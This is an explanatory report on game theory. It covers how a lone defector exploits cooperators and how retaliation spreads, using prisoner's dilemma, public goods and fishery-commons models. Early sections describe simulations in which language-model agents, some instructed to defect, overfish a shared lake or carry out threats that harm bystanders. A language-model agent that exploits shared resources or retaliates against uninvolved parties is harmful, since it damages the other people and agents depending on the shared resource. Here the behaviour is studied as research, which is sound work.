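# How one defector exploits cooperative agents, and how hostility then spreads through a group

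## The games, the strategies and the question

In game theory, a member of a group cooperates when it gives something up to benefit the group, and defects when it withholds that contribution for private gain. If most members cooperate, one that defects may gain more than any of them. The defector can keep exploiting the others if they continue to cooperate, but if they retaliate, they may also harm members who did nothing wrong.

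*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which four language-model agents share a lake. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. Every month the agents privately decide how much to fish, then see what each of them took and discuss it. In some simulations all four agents cooperate; in others, one is instructed to defect. Using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the cooperative group's fish stock lasted all 12 rounds, and the group caught 120 tons per agent. With one defector, the stock lasted 6.0 rounds on average across six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, and the catch fell to about 55 tons per agent. One sample plan for a greedy agent has it take 25 tons in each of the first five rounds, 18 in the sixth and the last 2 in the seventh, for a total of 145.

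That 145 is a forecast in a plan, and the published catches are averages over all four agents. So the experiment shows the damage to the group but not what the defector itself earned. The defector's earnings are easy to calculate in simpler games.

### Two players, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma has two players and two moves. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in 1950. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. A player gets T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard in the 1980s. The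 row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) explains that for repeated play, theorists usually add the condition that R exceeds the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5). Otherwise a pair could do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating.

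In the repeated game, the same two players meet over many rounds and remember what happened in earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. At δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, so endless mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 3/(1 − δ) = 30. δ can also represent the probability that another round will follow. When δ is high, a defector has more to lose if its partner retaliates.

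In theory, cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If they know, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the encyclopedia entry reports that in long games of known length, real people play much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

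### Groups and shared stocks

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used with students in Zurich, each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. A contributed token therefore returns 0.4 to each of the four players. The contributor is down 0.6, and the group as a whole is up 0.6. If every player contributes either everything or nothing, the outcomes are these:

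| Number of defectors | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches to defection always gains 12 tokens, and every other player loses 8. The lone defector, the one member that defects while the others start out cooperating, gets 44 tokens, the highest payoff in the table. If two players defect, each still gets more than the 32 tokens each player gets under full cooperation, but if three defect, each gets only 28.

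Defecting in retaliation harms only the partner in the two-player game, but in a group it also harms the members who cooperated. Suppose one of the three contributors above responds to the lone defector by keeping its own tokens in the next round. The defector drops from 44 to 36, and the two members who still contribute drop from 24 to 16 each, so two thirds of the damage falls on them. The retaliator rises from 24 to 36. Because the retaliator gains, an observer who sees only the contributions cannot tell whether anger, fear or greed motivated the retaliation.

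A common-pool resource is a stock, such as fish or pasture, that every member can draw on and that renews itself at a limited rate. What one member takes is gone for the rest, and overuse can reduce or end everyone's later income. The fishery above is an example. It comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever the agents leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit, and fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons. The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves the next month's stock no smaller than this month's, which is 50 tons for a full lake.

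In a commons, the defector that does the most damage does not necessarily earn the most, even if nobody reacts to it. Under these rules, if three agents take 10 tons a month each and the fourth takes 25, the lake starts the first four months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the agents empty it in the fourth. The defector has landed 75 tons by then and can add at most 25, for a total of 100. That is far more than its neighbours get, but less than the 120 tons it would have had by cooperating and taking 10 a month for the full year. If it takes 20 tons a month instead of 25, the total monthly catch is exactly 50, the stock never shrinks, and after a year the defector has 240 tons while each neighbour has 120. An equal split of the sustainable catch would have given each of the four 150.

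### Strategies with and without memory

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move after any possible history of play. A history-ignoring agent is one whose choices do not depend on past play. One kind is the unconditional cooperator, which always cooperates. Another kind cooperates with a fixed probability, say 80 percent, in every round.

Other strategies use the record of past moves. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists several that repetition makes possible, and three matter most here. An agent playing tit for tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. An agent playing grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for ever. This is the most severe threat available, and it leaves no way to recover from a mistake. An agent playing generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and sometimes cooperates after a defection.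 Karl Sigmund, a Viennese mathematician, studied this last strategy with Martin Nowak.

Forgiveness is useful because players make mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they start to alternate defections. In a long game with any fixed error rate below one half, their average payoff falls towards 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Forgiving some defections breaks the cycle, but forgiving too many lets a partner exploit the forgiver. At the standard payoffs, a player can safely forgive at most one defection in three. A partner that deliberately defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 if the player retaliates in the next round (0 instead of 3). If later rounds count fully, the partner therefore comes out ahead unless the player retaliates at least two times in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rate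 of forgiveness for these payoffs as 25 percent, but the formula it prints, from work by Per Molander in 1985, yields one third.

In groups, the strategy closest to tit for tat is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if enough others have done so. Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55 percent of their 140 participants as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders, who contributed nothing no matter how much the others gave.

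### Exploitation, hostility and memory

In this report, exploitation means that one agent makes a lasting gain, above what mutual cooperation would give it, at the expense of agents that cooperate with it. Scoring 5 points in a single round is not exploitation if the partner's retaliation then cancels the gain. Hostility means defection, punishment or sabotage aimed at others in response to harm suffered or expected. Either can occur without the other. A defector among unconditional cooperators exploits them for as long as the game lasts and meets no hostility. Two tit-for-tat players caught in a cycle of retaliation are hostile, but neither exploits the other.

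A second sample plan from Kulshreshtha and colleagues illustrates hostility in a commons. An agent takes 8 tons or less a month and warns that it will take 40 tons a month, permanently, if anyone exceeds that limit. In the seventh round another agent takes 15 tons, and the first agent carries out its threat. If the lake is full and the other three agents take 8 tons each, the total catch is 64 tons a month, and at that rate the stock runs out in the third month. The two bystanders lose their livelihood along with the offender. This is misdirected retaliation, meaning retaliation that falls on someone other than the agent that caused the harm.

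Two questions follow. When does a lone defector gain most? And when do the others' answers spread harm among themselves?

Memory affects both how well a defector does and how hostility spreads. If nobody's next move depends on the past, the best reply is to defect in every round, since defecting has no later consequences. Agents that remember can remove that advantage by retaliating, but then an accident or a third party's defection can also set off retaliation. Much depends on what they remember. GovSim's agents see each individual's catch and can single out the one that overfished. Participants in the Zurich experiment learned only their group's total, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so a contributor who felt cheated could not identify the free rider or follow them into the next group. Agents can also respond to a defector without hostility. Piatti and colleagues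 placed a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, among four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had already spent three months together. Resources lasted 6.6 months on average, compared with 9.3 without such a newcomer, but in one run the four persuaded the newcomer to take a smaller catch.

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Mathematical theory gives exact conditions, which hold only as far as its assumptions about payoffs, memory and error do. Simulated populations can follow many strategies over long periods, but the outcome depends heavily on which strategies the modeller includes. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments but finished fourteenth of fifty in a close replication some twenty years later. Experiments with people can separate motives. Fischbacher and Gächter asked each participant how much they would contribute at every possible average of the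 others' contributions, and so measured willingness to cooperate separately from beliefs about what others would do. Their participants were students playing anonymously for about 35 Swiss francs, conditions quite unlike a dispute between neighbours. With language-model agents in games, a researcher can replace one member and rerun everything else. In *Social Priors* (2026), exchanging one of five agents in the GovSim fishery for a more prosocial or antisocial one changed the outcome for the whole group. Such results are specific to the models and prompts used. If the researchers tell the defector to defect, they learn how defection affects a group but not how often a model would defect unasked. Studies of agents with real tools in shared systems can show whether the same behaviour affects actual files and services, though an incident without a comparison group gives little evidence about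 causes. Tests of countermeasures show how well a measure works against the defectors in the test, but a defector that adapts to the measure may do better.

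## Theory: when a lone defector gains most

### One round against a partner without memory

Suppose a defector meets a history-ignoring partner that cooperates with probability q. By defecting, it gets T if the partner cooperates and P if the partner defects, which averages qT + (1 − q)P. By cooperating it would have averaged qR + (1 − q)S. The difference is what defection gains in one round:

gain = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

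With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates. The gain is 1 point against a partner that never cooperates, 1.8 against one that cooperates 80 percent of the time, and 2 against one that always cooperates.

At these payoffs, the gain from defecting is largest against the most cooperative partner, but only because T − R (2 points) is larger than P − S (1 point). If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, which still make a prisoner's dilemma, the gain is 2 − q, which is smallest against a partner that always cooperates. In the Zurich public goods game, the gain is 12 tokens however many of the others contribute.

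The defector's total payoff, by contrast, always rises with q. It equals P + q(T − P), and T exceeds P in every prisoner's dilemma. At the standard payoffs it is 1 + 4q, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation once q is above one half. Above that point the defector exploits its partner in the full sense, because the partner never reacts and the gain lasts as long as the game does. At q = 0.8 the defector averages 4.2 points a round and the partner 0.2.

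### Repetition and deterrence

Now let the same two players meet again and again, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. The defector's total payoff depends on the partner's strategy:

| Partner | Defector always cooperates | Defector always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 50 |
| Tit for tat or grim trigger | 30 | 14 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 5 points in every round, worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. Against tit for tat or grim trigger, it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round. The later rounds are worth 9 in total, so the defector earns 14 instead of 50.

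How patient must the defector be before the threat works? Under grim trigger, cooperating is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays more when

δ > (T − R)/(T − P)

which is 2/4, or 0.5, at the standard payoffs. Tit for tat requires more patience, because a defector can make peace with it. It gains 2 points by defecting once, loses 3 by cooperating while the partner retaliates, and then both cooperate again. That detour loses money only if 3δ exceeds 2, so δ must be above two thirds. For values between 0.5 and two thirds, grim trigger deters the defector and tit for tat does not.

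In a group, deterrence also depends on how many members retaliate. In the four-player public goods game, full cooperation pays each player 32 tokens and a lone defector gets 44. If the other three all respond by contributing nothing in later rounds, the defector drops to 20, and the same formula gives a threshold of 12/24 = 0.5. If one of the three keeps contributing regardless, the defector drops only to 28, and δ must exceed 0.75. If two keep contributing, the defector still gets 36 in every later round, more than the 32 from cooperating, so the one remaining retaliator cannot deter it at any δ.

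### Mixed populations

Real groups contain both kinds of partner. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally, the rest play tit for tat or grim trigger, and the defector draws one partner at random for a long game. Its expected score is 50x + 14(1 − x) if it always defects and 30 if it always cooperates. Always defecting scores higher once x exceeds 16/36, or about 44 percent.

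Below that share, the retaliators protect the unconditional cooperators, who are indistinguishable from them until someone defects. More patience raises the threshold only slightly. At these payoffs it is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 49 percent at δ = 0.99 and never reaches 50 percent. Once half the population cooperates unconditionally, constant defection beats constant cooperation however much the defector values the future.

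A defector that can tell partners apart can gain without a minimum share of unconditional cooperators. It gets 50 by defecting against them and 30 by cooperating with everyone else, so it expects 30 + 20x, which is more than 30 at any share x above zero.

A defector may not need a label to tell retaliators from unconditional cooperators, since it can test its partner. It can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second while it watches the reply, and then settle on whichever behaviour earns more from that partner. Against tit for tat, the test gives a total of 29.3, compared with 30 for always cooperating. The loss is small because tit for tat forgives, which repairs accidental defections but also helps a defector search for victims. Against an unconditional cooperator, the total is 48.2. If all the retaliators play tit for tat, testing is therefore worthwhile once about 4 percent of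 the population cooperates unconditionally. If they all play grim trigger, the test ruins the relationship with each of them, and unconditional cooperators would have to make up 48 percent of the population before testing was worthwhile.

### A stock that runs out

In a commons, overuse can hurt a defector even if no neighbour reacts. If the GovSim lake is full and three neighbours each take 10 tons a month whatever happens, the defector can take 20 tons every month without shrinking the stock, or take 70 tons at once and leave nothing.

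This is the choice a player faces against grim trigger, with T = 70, R = 20 and P = 0. The formula gives a threshold of 50/70, or about 0.71. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 200 tons and the grab is worth 70. Once the stock collapses, the defector gets nothing in every later round, just as under permanent retaliation, but no player has to remember the defection.

The defector can sustainably take at most 50 tons a month minus its neighbours' total catch. If each neighbour took its equal share of 12.5 tons, only 12.5 would remain for the defector, and it could not exploit anyone for long. But each neighbour takes 2.5 tons less than its share, so the defector can keep taking 7.5 tons a month more than an equal share, which is exactly the total its neighbours forgo.

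This limit protects a commons less well when the defector knows which month is the last or expects a second defector. If it knows that the twelfth month is the last, it can take 20 tons a month for eleven months and 70 in the twelfth, for a total of 290 tons instead of 240. If it expects a second defector to empty the lake next month, it gains nothing by leaving fish behind.

### Partners that cannot find the defector

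Retaliation deters defection only if it reaches the defector. Under random matching, which pairs members of a population by chance in each round, an anonymous defector can move on before its victim retaliates. Even a victim that remembers every round cannot identify its next partner. The defector's past actions therefore do not change the chance that its next partner cooperates, just as if that partner ignored history, so the one-round formula applies in every round.

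If a victim in a group of 100 takes revenge on the next member it meets, the chance that this member is the culprit is 1 in 99. Revenge would lower the culprit's payoff from 5 points to 1, so its expected loss is about 0.04 points, compared with the 2 points it gained from the original defection. In the other 98 cases, the revenge hurts someone else. The exception is contagious punishment, covered in the next section, in which victims pass defection on until it returns to its source.

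Recognising past partners helps only if the same members meet often enough. Suppose each of N members plays grim trigger separately against every other member, remembering only what that member did to it. A defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) at each later meeting with the same partner. At δ = 0.9, all later rounds together weigh nine times as much as the current one, and the chance of meeting that partner in any given round is 1/(N − 1). The expected loss is therefore 18/(N − 1), which exceeds the 2-point gain only when N is below 10. In groups of 10 or more, members' own experience is not enough to deter defection, and they need to learn what a stranger did to others.

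### Records of past behaviour

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that information about a partner's past behaviour often does not protect cooperators. In their model, a very large population plays the prisoner's dilemma under random matching. Before each game, an agent privately sees a few of its partner's past acts towards others, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. Most agents adopt whatever strategy gives them the highest long-run payoff. A small fraction are committed agents, who follow a fixed rule regardless of payoff, such as choosing by coin toss in every round. Heller and Mohlin then ask which behaviour survives among the other agents as the committed fraction shrinks towards zero.

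Heller and Mohlin call a dilemma offensive when T − R exceeds P − S, so that defecting in a single round gains most against a partner likely to cooperate. In a defensive dilemma, P − S is larger, and defecting gains most against a partner likely to defect. The standard payoffs give an offensive dilemma, while T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 give a defensive one.

The theorem shows that in offensive dilemmas, the only equilibrium is for all the uncommitted agents to defect constantly, however many past acts each agent sees. Some agents defect more often than others, so a partner with more recorded defections is more likely to defect again. In an offensive dilemma, an agent that means to defect some of the time should therefore do it against partners with clean records, where it gains most. This means that a clean record attracts defection. An agent that always defects collects the gain in every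 round, and the others treat it no worse than they treat a cooperator, so uncommitted agents have no reason to cooperate.

In defensive dilemmas, cooperation can survive if agents see at least two of a partner's past acts. There is essentially one way to sustain it. Uncommitted agents all cooperate if they see no defections, all defect if they see two or more, and some defect while others cooperate if they see exactly one.

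Punishing only some single defections deters exploitation without making cooperation collapse. If agents saw two acts and nobody punished a single defection, an agent could defect in one round out of 100 and almost always go unpunished, because a partner would see two defections in only one of 10,000 samples. If everybody punished a single defection, each defection would provoke about two more, each of those would provoke another two, and cooperation would collapse.

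Heller and Mohlin work through an example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, in which each agent sees two of its partner's past acts and committed agents toss coins. An agent that sees one defection can infer that its partner has a 1/3 chance of being a coin-tosser, and therefore a 1/6 chance of defecting. Defecting against this partner gains 3 points if the partner defects and 1 if it cooperates, so the expected gain is 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. On average, two later partners will see the defection. If a share s of agents punishes a single defection, each of those partners retaliates with probability s, and each retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by 4 points (from 1 to −3). The expected loss is therefore 8s, which equals the expected gain when s = 1/6. At that share, nobody can do better by switching strategy. A constant defector earns about 0 a round while the others earn about 1, because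 every uncommitted partner sees two defections and defects.

Committed agents have an effect out of proportion to their numbers. Without them, theorists can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, for example by having everyone follow strategies that leave their partners exactly indifferent between the two moves, and so with no reason to depart from the rule. Once a few committed agents are present, agents can use a partner's record to help predict its next move, and they are no longer indifferent. This happens with almost any behavior by the committed agents, as long as they do not all behave exactly like everyone else. A lone defector that never changes its behavior can therefore undermine cooperation without exploiting anyone on a large scale, because the others must take it into account.

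Showing agents more of the past does not necessarily help. Heller and Mohlin show that if each agent also sees what its partner's earlier opponents did, cooperation survives only when T − R is less than half of R − S, the loss that a defection inflicts on a cooperator. The standard payoffs fail this condition too, since T − R is 2 and half of R − S is 1.5. Showing less works in every prisoner's dilemma. If the record leaves out how a partner behaved towards defectors, an agent can retaliate against a defector without damaging its own reputation, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

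The result for offensive dilemmas is strongest when agents respond only to the sample they observe. If agents can also use their own history and the date, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible, so partial cooperation may still be possible. But Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, found the same divide with a different model. Their agents have limited lifetimes, and each carries a count of its own defections, which errors occasionally increase. Two agents cooperate only if both counts are below some threshold.

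This rule supports cooperation when (T − R)/(R − P) is less than (P − S)/(R − S), which is a stricter condition than the game being defensive. Heller and Mohlin's example fails it, with 1 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Even when the condition holds, some agents don't cooperate, because errors eventually push well-meaning agents over the tolerance and nothing restores their standing. With long lives and rare errors, the cooperating share can reach (P − S)/(R − S), or about 71 percent in one of the paper's examples. In offensive dilemmas, records of this kind cannot robustly support any cooperation. Clark and colleagues point out that Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used an offensive game in their well-known 1981 article. Its payoffs are equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most familiar in the field, and in a game with those payoffs a stranger's record gives little protection.

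### Extortion

A constant defector does well only while its partner fails to respond. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a way to exploit a partner that does respond, provided that it responds by pursuing its own score. The extortioner, as later papers call such a player, mixes cooperation and defection so that its surplus over P is always a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus:

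extortioner's score − P = χ × (partner's score − P)

The multiple χ is the extortion factor, and scores are averages per round over an endless game without discounting. No behaviour by the partner can break this relation. For the standard payoffs and a factor of 3, Press and Dyson give the following strategy, which uses only the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates |
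|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner settles into cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. That gives it (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points a round and leaves the partner with (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. The surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, in the promised ratio of three to one. Other partners fare as follows:

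| Partner | Extortioner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner's best option is to cooperate every time. Consider a partner that makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own score. Every improvement it finds raises the extortioner's surplus by three times as much, and the partner ends up cooperating fully with an opponent that defects in more than a third of all rounds. Press and Dyson ran such adjustments numerically with a factor of 5. The partner reached full cooperation in every run, where it scored 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94. They did not prove that every path must end there. (Exploitation can also emerge when both sides learn, which is a matter for simulation.)

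A longer memory does not help the partner either. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy based on a longer history produces the same scores as some strategy based on one round. Being willing to give up points can help. A partner that understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate in the hope of getting better terms. It then loses 0.91 points a round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal is useless if the extortioner will not change its strategy.

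Tit for tat resists extortion without having to detect it. The extortioner eventually defects, tit for tat retaliates, and the two settle into mutual defection, which the extortioner never leaves and which gives each player 1 point per round. This makes extortion a poor choice in the mixed population described earlier. Without discounting, an extortioner with a factor of 3 beats a plain cooperator only if more than 73 percent of partners cooperate unconditionally, whereas a constant defector needs just over 50 percent. Extortion is useful against partners that adapt, but when partners never change, constant defection takes more from unconditional cooperators and loses no more to retaliators.

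Extortioners also do badly against each other. As Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, observed, two of them hold each other to P, or 1 point a round. In a population where successful strategies spread, an extortioner that prospers meets more and more of its own kind. Among unconditional cooperators, the strategy with a factor of 3 would spread until extortioners made up four ninths of the population, and at that point both types would score the same. (The match with the 44 percent above is a coincidence.)

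Even that balance is fragile. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that tit for tat, constant defection and a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift can each invade such a mixture. An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. In their simulations, extortion persisted only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a neighbour matters more than scoring well.

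Extortion can last, however, when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that the advantage goes to whichever population evolves more slowly. In one simulation the slower side got more than 90 percent of the surplus. To keep this advantage, though, it has to continue extorting rather than switch to constant defection. Once its partners cooperate fully, an extortioner could earn 5 points a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting, but its partners would then have no reason to go on cooperating.

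Within a single population, the strategies that spread are closer to the opposite of extortion. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous strategies, which fix a relation between the two players' losses relative to R. If the partner departs from mutual cooperation, both players score below R, and the generous player scores lower. The partner can outscore the generous player but cannot score more than it would have by cooperating, so it cannot exploit the generous player in the sense used here. In simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion, generous strategies took over. Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, in all but the smallest populations, selection does not favour replacing the more robust generous strategies with any other strategy.

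These results depend on how strategies spread. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed agents on networks, where each plays only its neighbours. Extortioners died out when agents copied more successful neighbours. When each agent instead tried strategies at random and tended to keep those that gave higher payoffs, extortioners survived if the temptation to defect was large enough or if some agents had many more neighbours than others. Unconditional cooperators survived alongside them, because a cooperator surrounded by extortioners still earns something, while one surrounded by constant defectors does not.

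An extortioner avoids its main weakness if it can recognise its own kind. Adami and Hintze considered agents that carry a visible tag and cooperate with others who carry it. These agents use a related coercive strategy on everyone else, which holds an opponent to 2 points a round whatever the opponent does. They displace constant defectors if they start as more than 20 percent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, since outsiders can evolve to imitate the tag, and the group would then have to agree on a new one.

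## Theory: how one defection spreads

### Retaliation against strangers

A victim that cannot recognise the member that cheated it can still punish that member by defecting against everyone it meets from then on. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation this way even if each knows only its own experience. The strategy is grim trigger applied to the whole population. Every member starts out cooperating and continues as long as all its games have ended in mutual cooperation. After any other outcome, it defects forever.

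Suppose ten members pair up at random each round and one of them defects. If I of the N members are defecting, each defector has a (N − I)/(N − 1) chance of meeting a cooperator and turning it into a defector, so the expected number of new defectors is I(N − I)/(N − 1). The first row of the table uses the average number of defectors after each round as I for the next. This overstates the spread a little, and the second row gives the exact averages over all possible pairings.

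| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members defecting (approximate) | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Members defecting (exact average) | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Chance that the first defector meets a cooperator | 100% | 89% | 69% | 41% | 14% | 3% |

*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) provides a method for calculating such figures and shows that a defector's earnings depend on how often it can still expect to meet cooperators. Here it meets only about 3.2 of them before everyone is defecting. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, a constant defector earns about 21 points in total, compared with 30 for cooperating, so the threat deters any member that cares enough about its future (δ above about 0.79).

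The punishment reaches the defector only through members who did nothing wrong. Shichijo (2012), in *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game*, models three players. The first two meet once, and then the third meets one of them each round, chosen by a coin toss. If the first player defects against the second, the second defects against the third, and the third then defects against the first. With payoffs of 100, 75, 45 and 10 and a discount factor δ of 0.75, the first player expects 187.5 from cooperating and 188.1 from defecting, so the threat narrowly fails to deter defection, though it would succeed at a δ of 0.753.

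Victims must also be willing to carry out the threat. A member that has just met the first defection knows that only one other member is defecting. If it keeps cooperating, it slows the spread and will meet more cooperators later. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that this can make cooperating the better choice. With ten members, the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, defecting is still better, because the victim gains 2 points now by defecting against a cooperator and loses about 1.3 later. But if T is 3.5 instead of 5, the gain is 0.5 and the later loss is about 0.8. The victim then does better to cooperate once more, so the threat is not credible. Kandori's theorem avoids this by assuming that S is low enough to make cooperating worse for the victim, which might meet the defector again. In this example S would have to be below about −1.5, and it would have to be lower still in a larger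 population, where that meeting is less likely.

Even where the threat works, a single mistake starts the spread shown in the table, and nothing stops it. On average, all ten members are defecting after 4.7 rounds, and each then earns 1 point a round instead of 3. Kandori recognised this weakness, and also wrote that under such a norm "innocent players will necessarily be punished".

Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) describes a version that allows recovery. At the end of each round, all members see the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is at or above a cutoff q̂, everyone goes back to cooperating whatever has happened, so an amnesty comes with probability 1 − q̂. Frequent amnesties weaken the deterrent, but as Pei explains, they also make victims more willing to punish, because there is less to gain from slowing a spread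 that will soon end. Ellison proved that if members are patient enough, some cutoff both deters defection and keeps victims willing to punish, whatever the payoffs. In the example with ten members and δ = 0.9, an amnesty can come in up to 12 percent of rounds at the standard payoffs, ending the hostility after about eight rounds on average. At T = 3.5, where Kandori's version fails, an amnesty in about 39 percent of rounds makes the threat credible again.

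Members can do without the shared random number if they are very patient. They might divide the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as the first game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as the second. A defection in one game then leaves the other nine intact. Repeated mistakes still end cooperation eventually, but if they are rare enough, members get most of the benefit before that happens.

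### Members that always defect

An amnesty does not help against a member that defects in every round, because defection starts spreading again at once. Ellison acknowledged that one such "crazy" player would defeat his strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, studied populations in which each member has a small chance of being a committed defector. Under contagious punishment, a patient group cooperates only if it contains no committed defectors. If that chance is 1 percent, 90 percent of groups of 10 have no committed defectors, compared with 37 percent of groups of 100 and fewer than 1 percent of groups of 500.

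Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other strategy sustains cooperation in large anonymous groups of this kind, however patient the members are. Any member can behave like a committed defector, and it will refrain only if one more defector would noticeably reduce the cooperation it receives. But in a large group, the number of committed defectors could lie anywhere in a wide range. Cooperation cannot fall noticeably with each additional defector across that range unless it is close to zero over most of it. A community can respond by splitting into smaller groups. The best size is on the order of 1/ε, or roughly 100 members when ε is 1 percent.

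Recognising partners helps much less than talking about them. The horizon 1/(1 − δ) measures how patient members are, and is 10 rounds at δ = 0.9. In a population of 10,000, members who rely only on their own experience of each partner need a horizon well above 10,000 rounds. Using other members' behaviour to infer who has defected might lower this requirement, but without communication no strategy works if the horizon is far below √10,000, or 100 rounds. If partners exchange lists of known defectors before each game, a horizon well above the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9, is enough. They can then defect against the members on the list and cooperate with everyone else.

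Such lists are useful only if members can tell who was at fault. Heller and Mohlin also considered agents who can see that one of their partner's earlier games went wrong, but not which player defected. At the standard payoffs, a defection gains 2 points and each later retaliation costs the defector 3, so deterring defection takes an average of at least two thirds of a retaliation per defection. Because the victim's record shows the same conflict, the victim suffers just as much retaliation. Each defection therefore leads to at least 4/3 new ones, and defection spreads until almost everyone defects. The spread dies out only if each defection leads to fewer than one new one, which requires T − R to be less than half of R − S. The same condition applies when agents see both players' moves.

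### Reciprocity in groups

In a public goods game, members may know who defected but be unable to withhold their contributions from that member alone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed reciprocity under these conditions in 1988. Their conditional cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if the number of others who contributed in the previous round meets a threshold. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) notes that with two players and a threshold of one, this strategy is tit for tat.

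In the four-player game described earlier, full cooperation pays 32 tokens each and full defection pays 20. Suppose three conditional cooperators share a group with a constant defector:

| The three contribute if | First round: defector, others | Every later round: defector, others |
|---|---|---|
| All three other members contributed | 44, 24 | 20, 20 |
| At least two other members contributed | 44, 24 | 44, 24 |

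The strict threshold deters a patient defector, but one mistake permanently ends cooperation. If a conditional cooperator accidentally fails to contribute once, the other three stop in the next round. The agent that made the mistake still contributes in that round, because it saw three contributions, and earns 8 tokens. Then it stops too, and no one ever sees enough contributions to start again.

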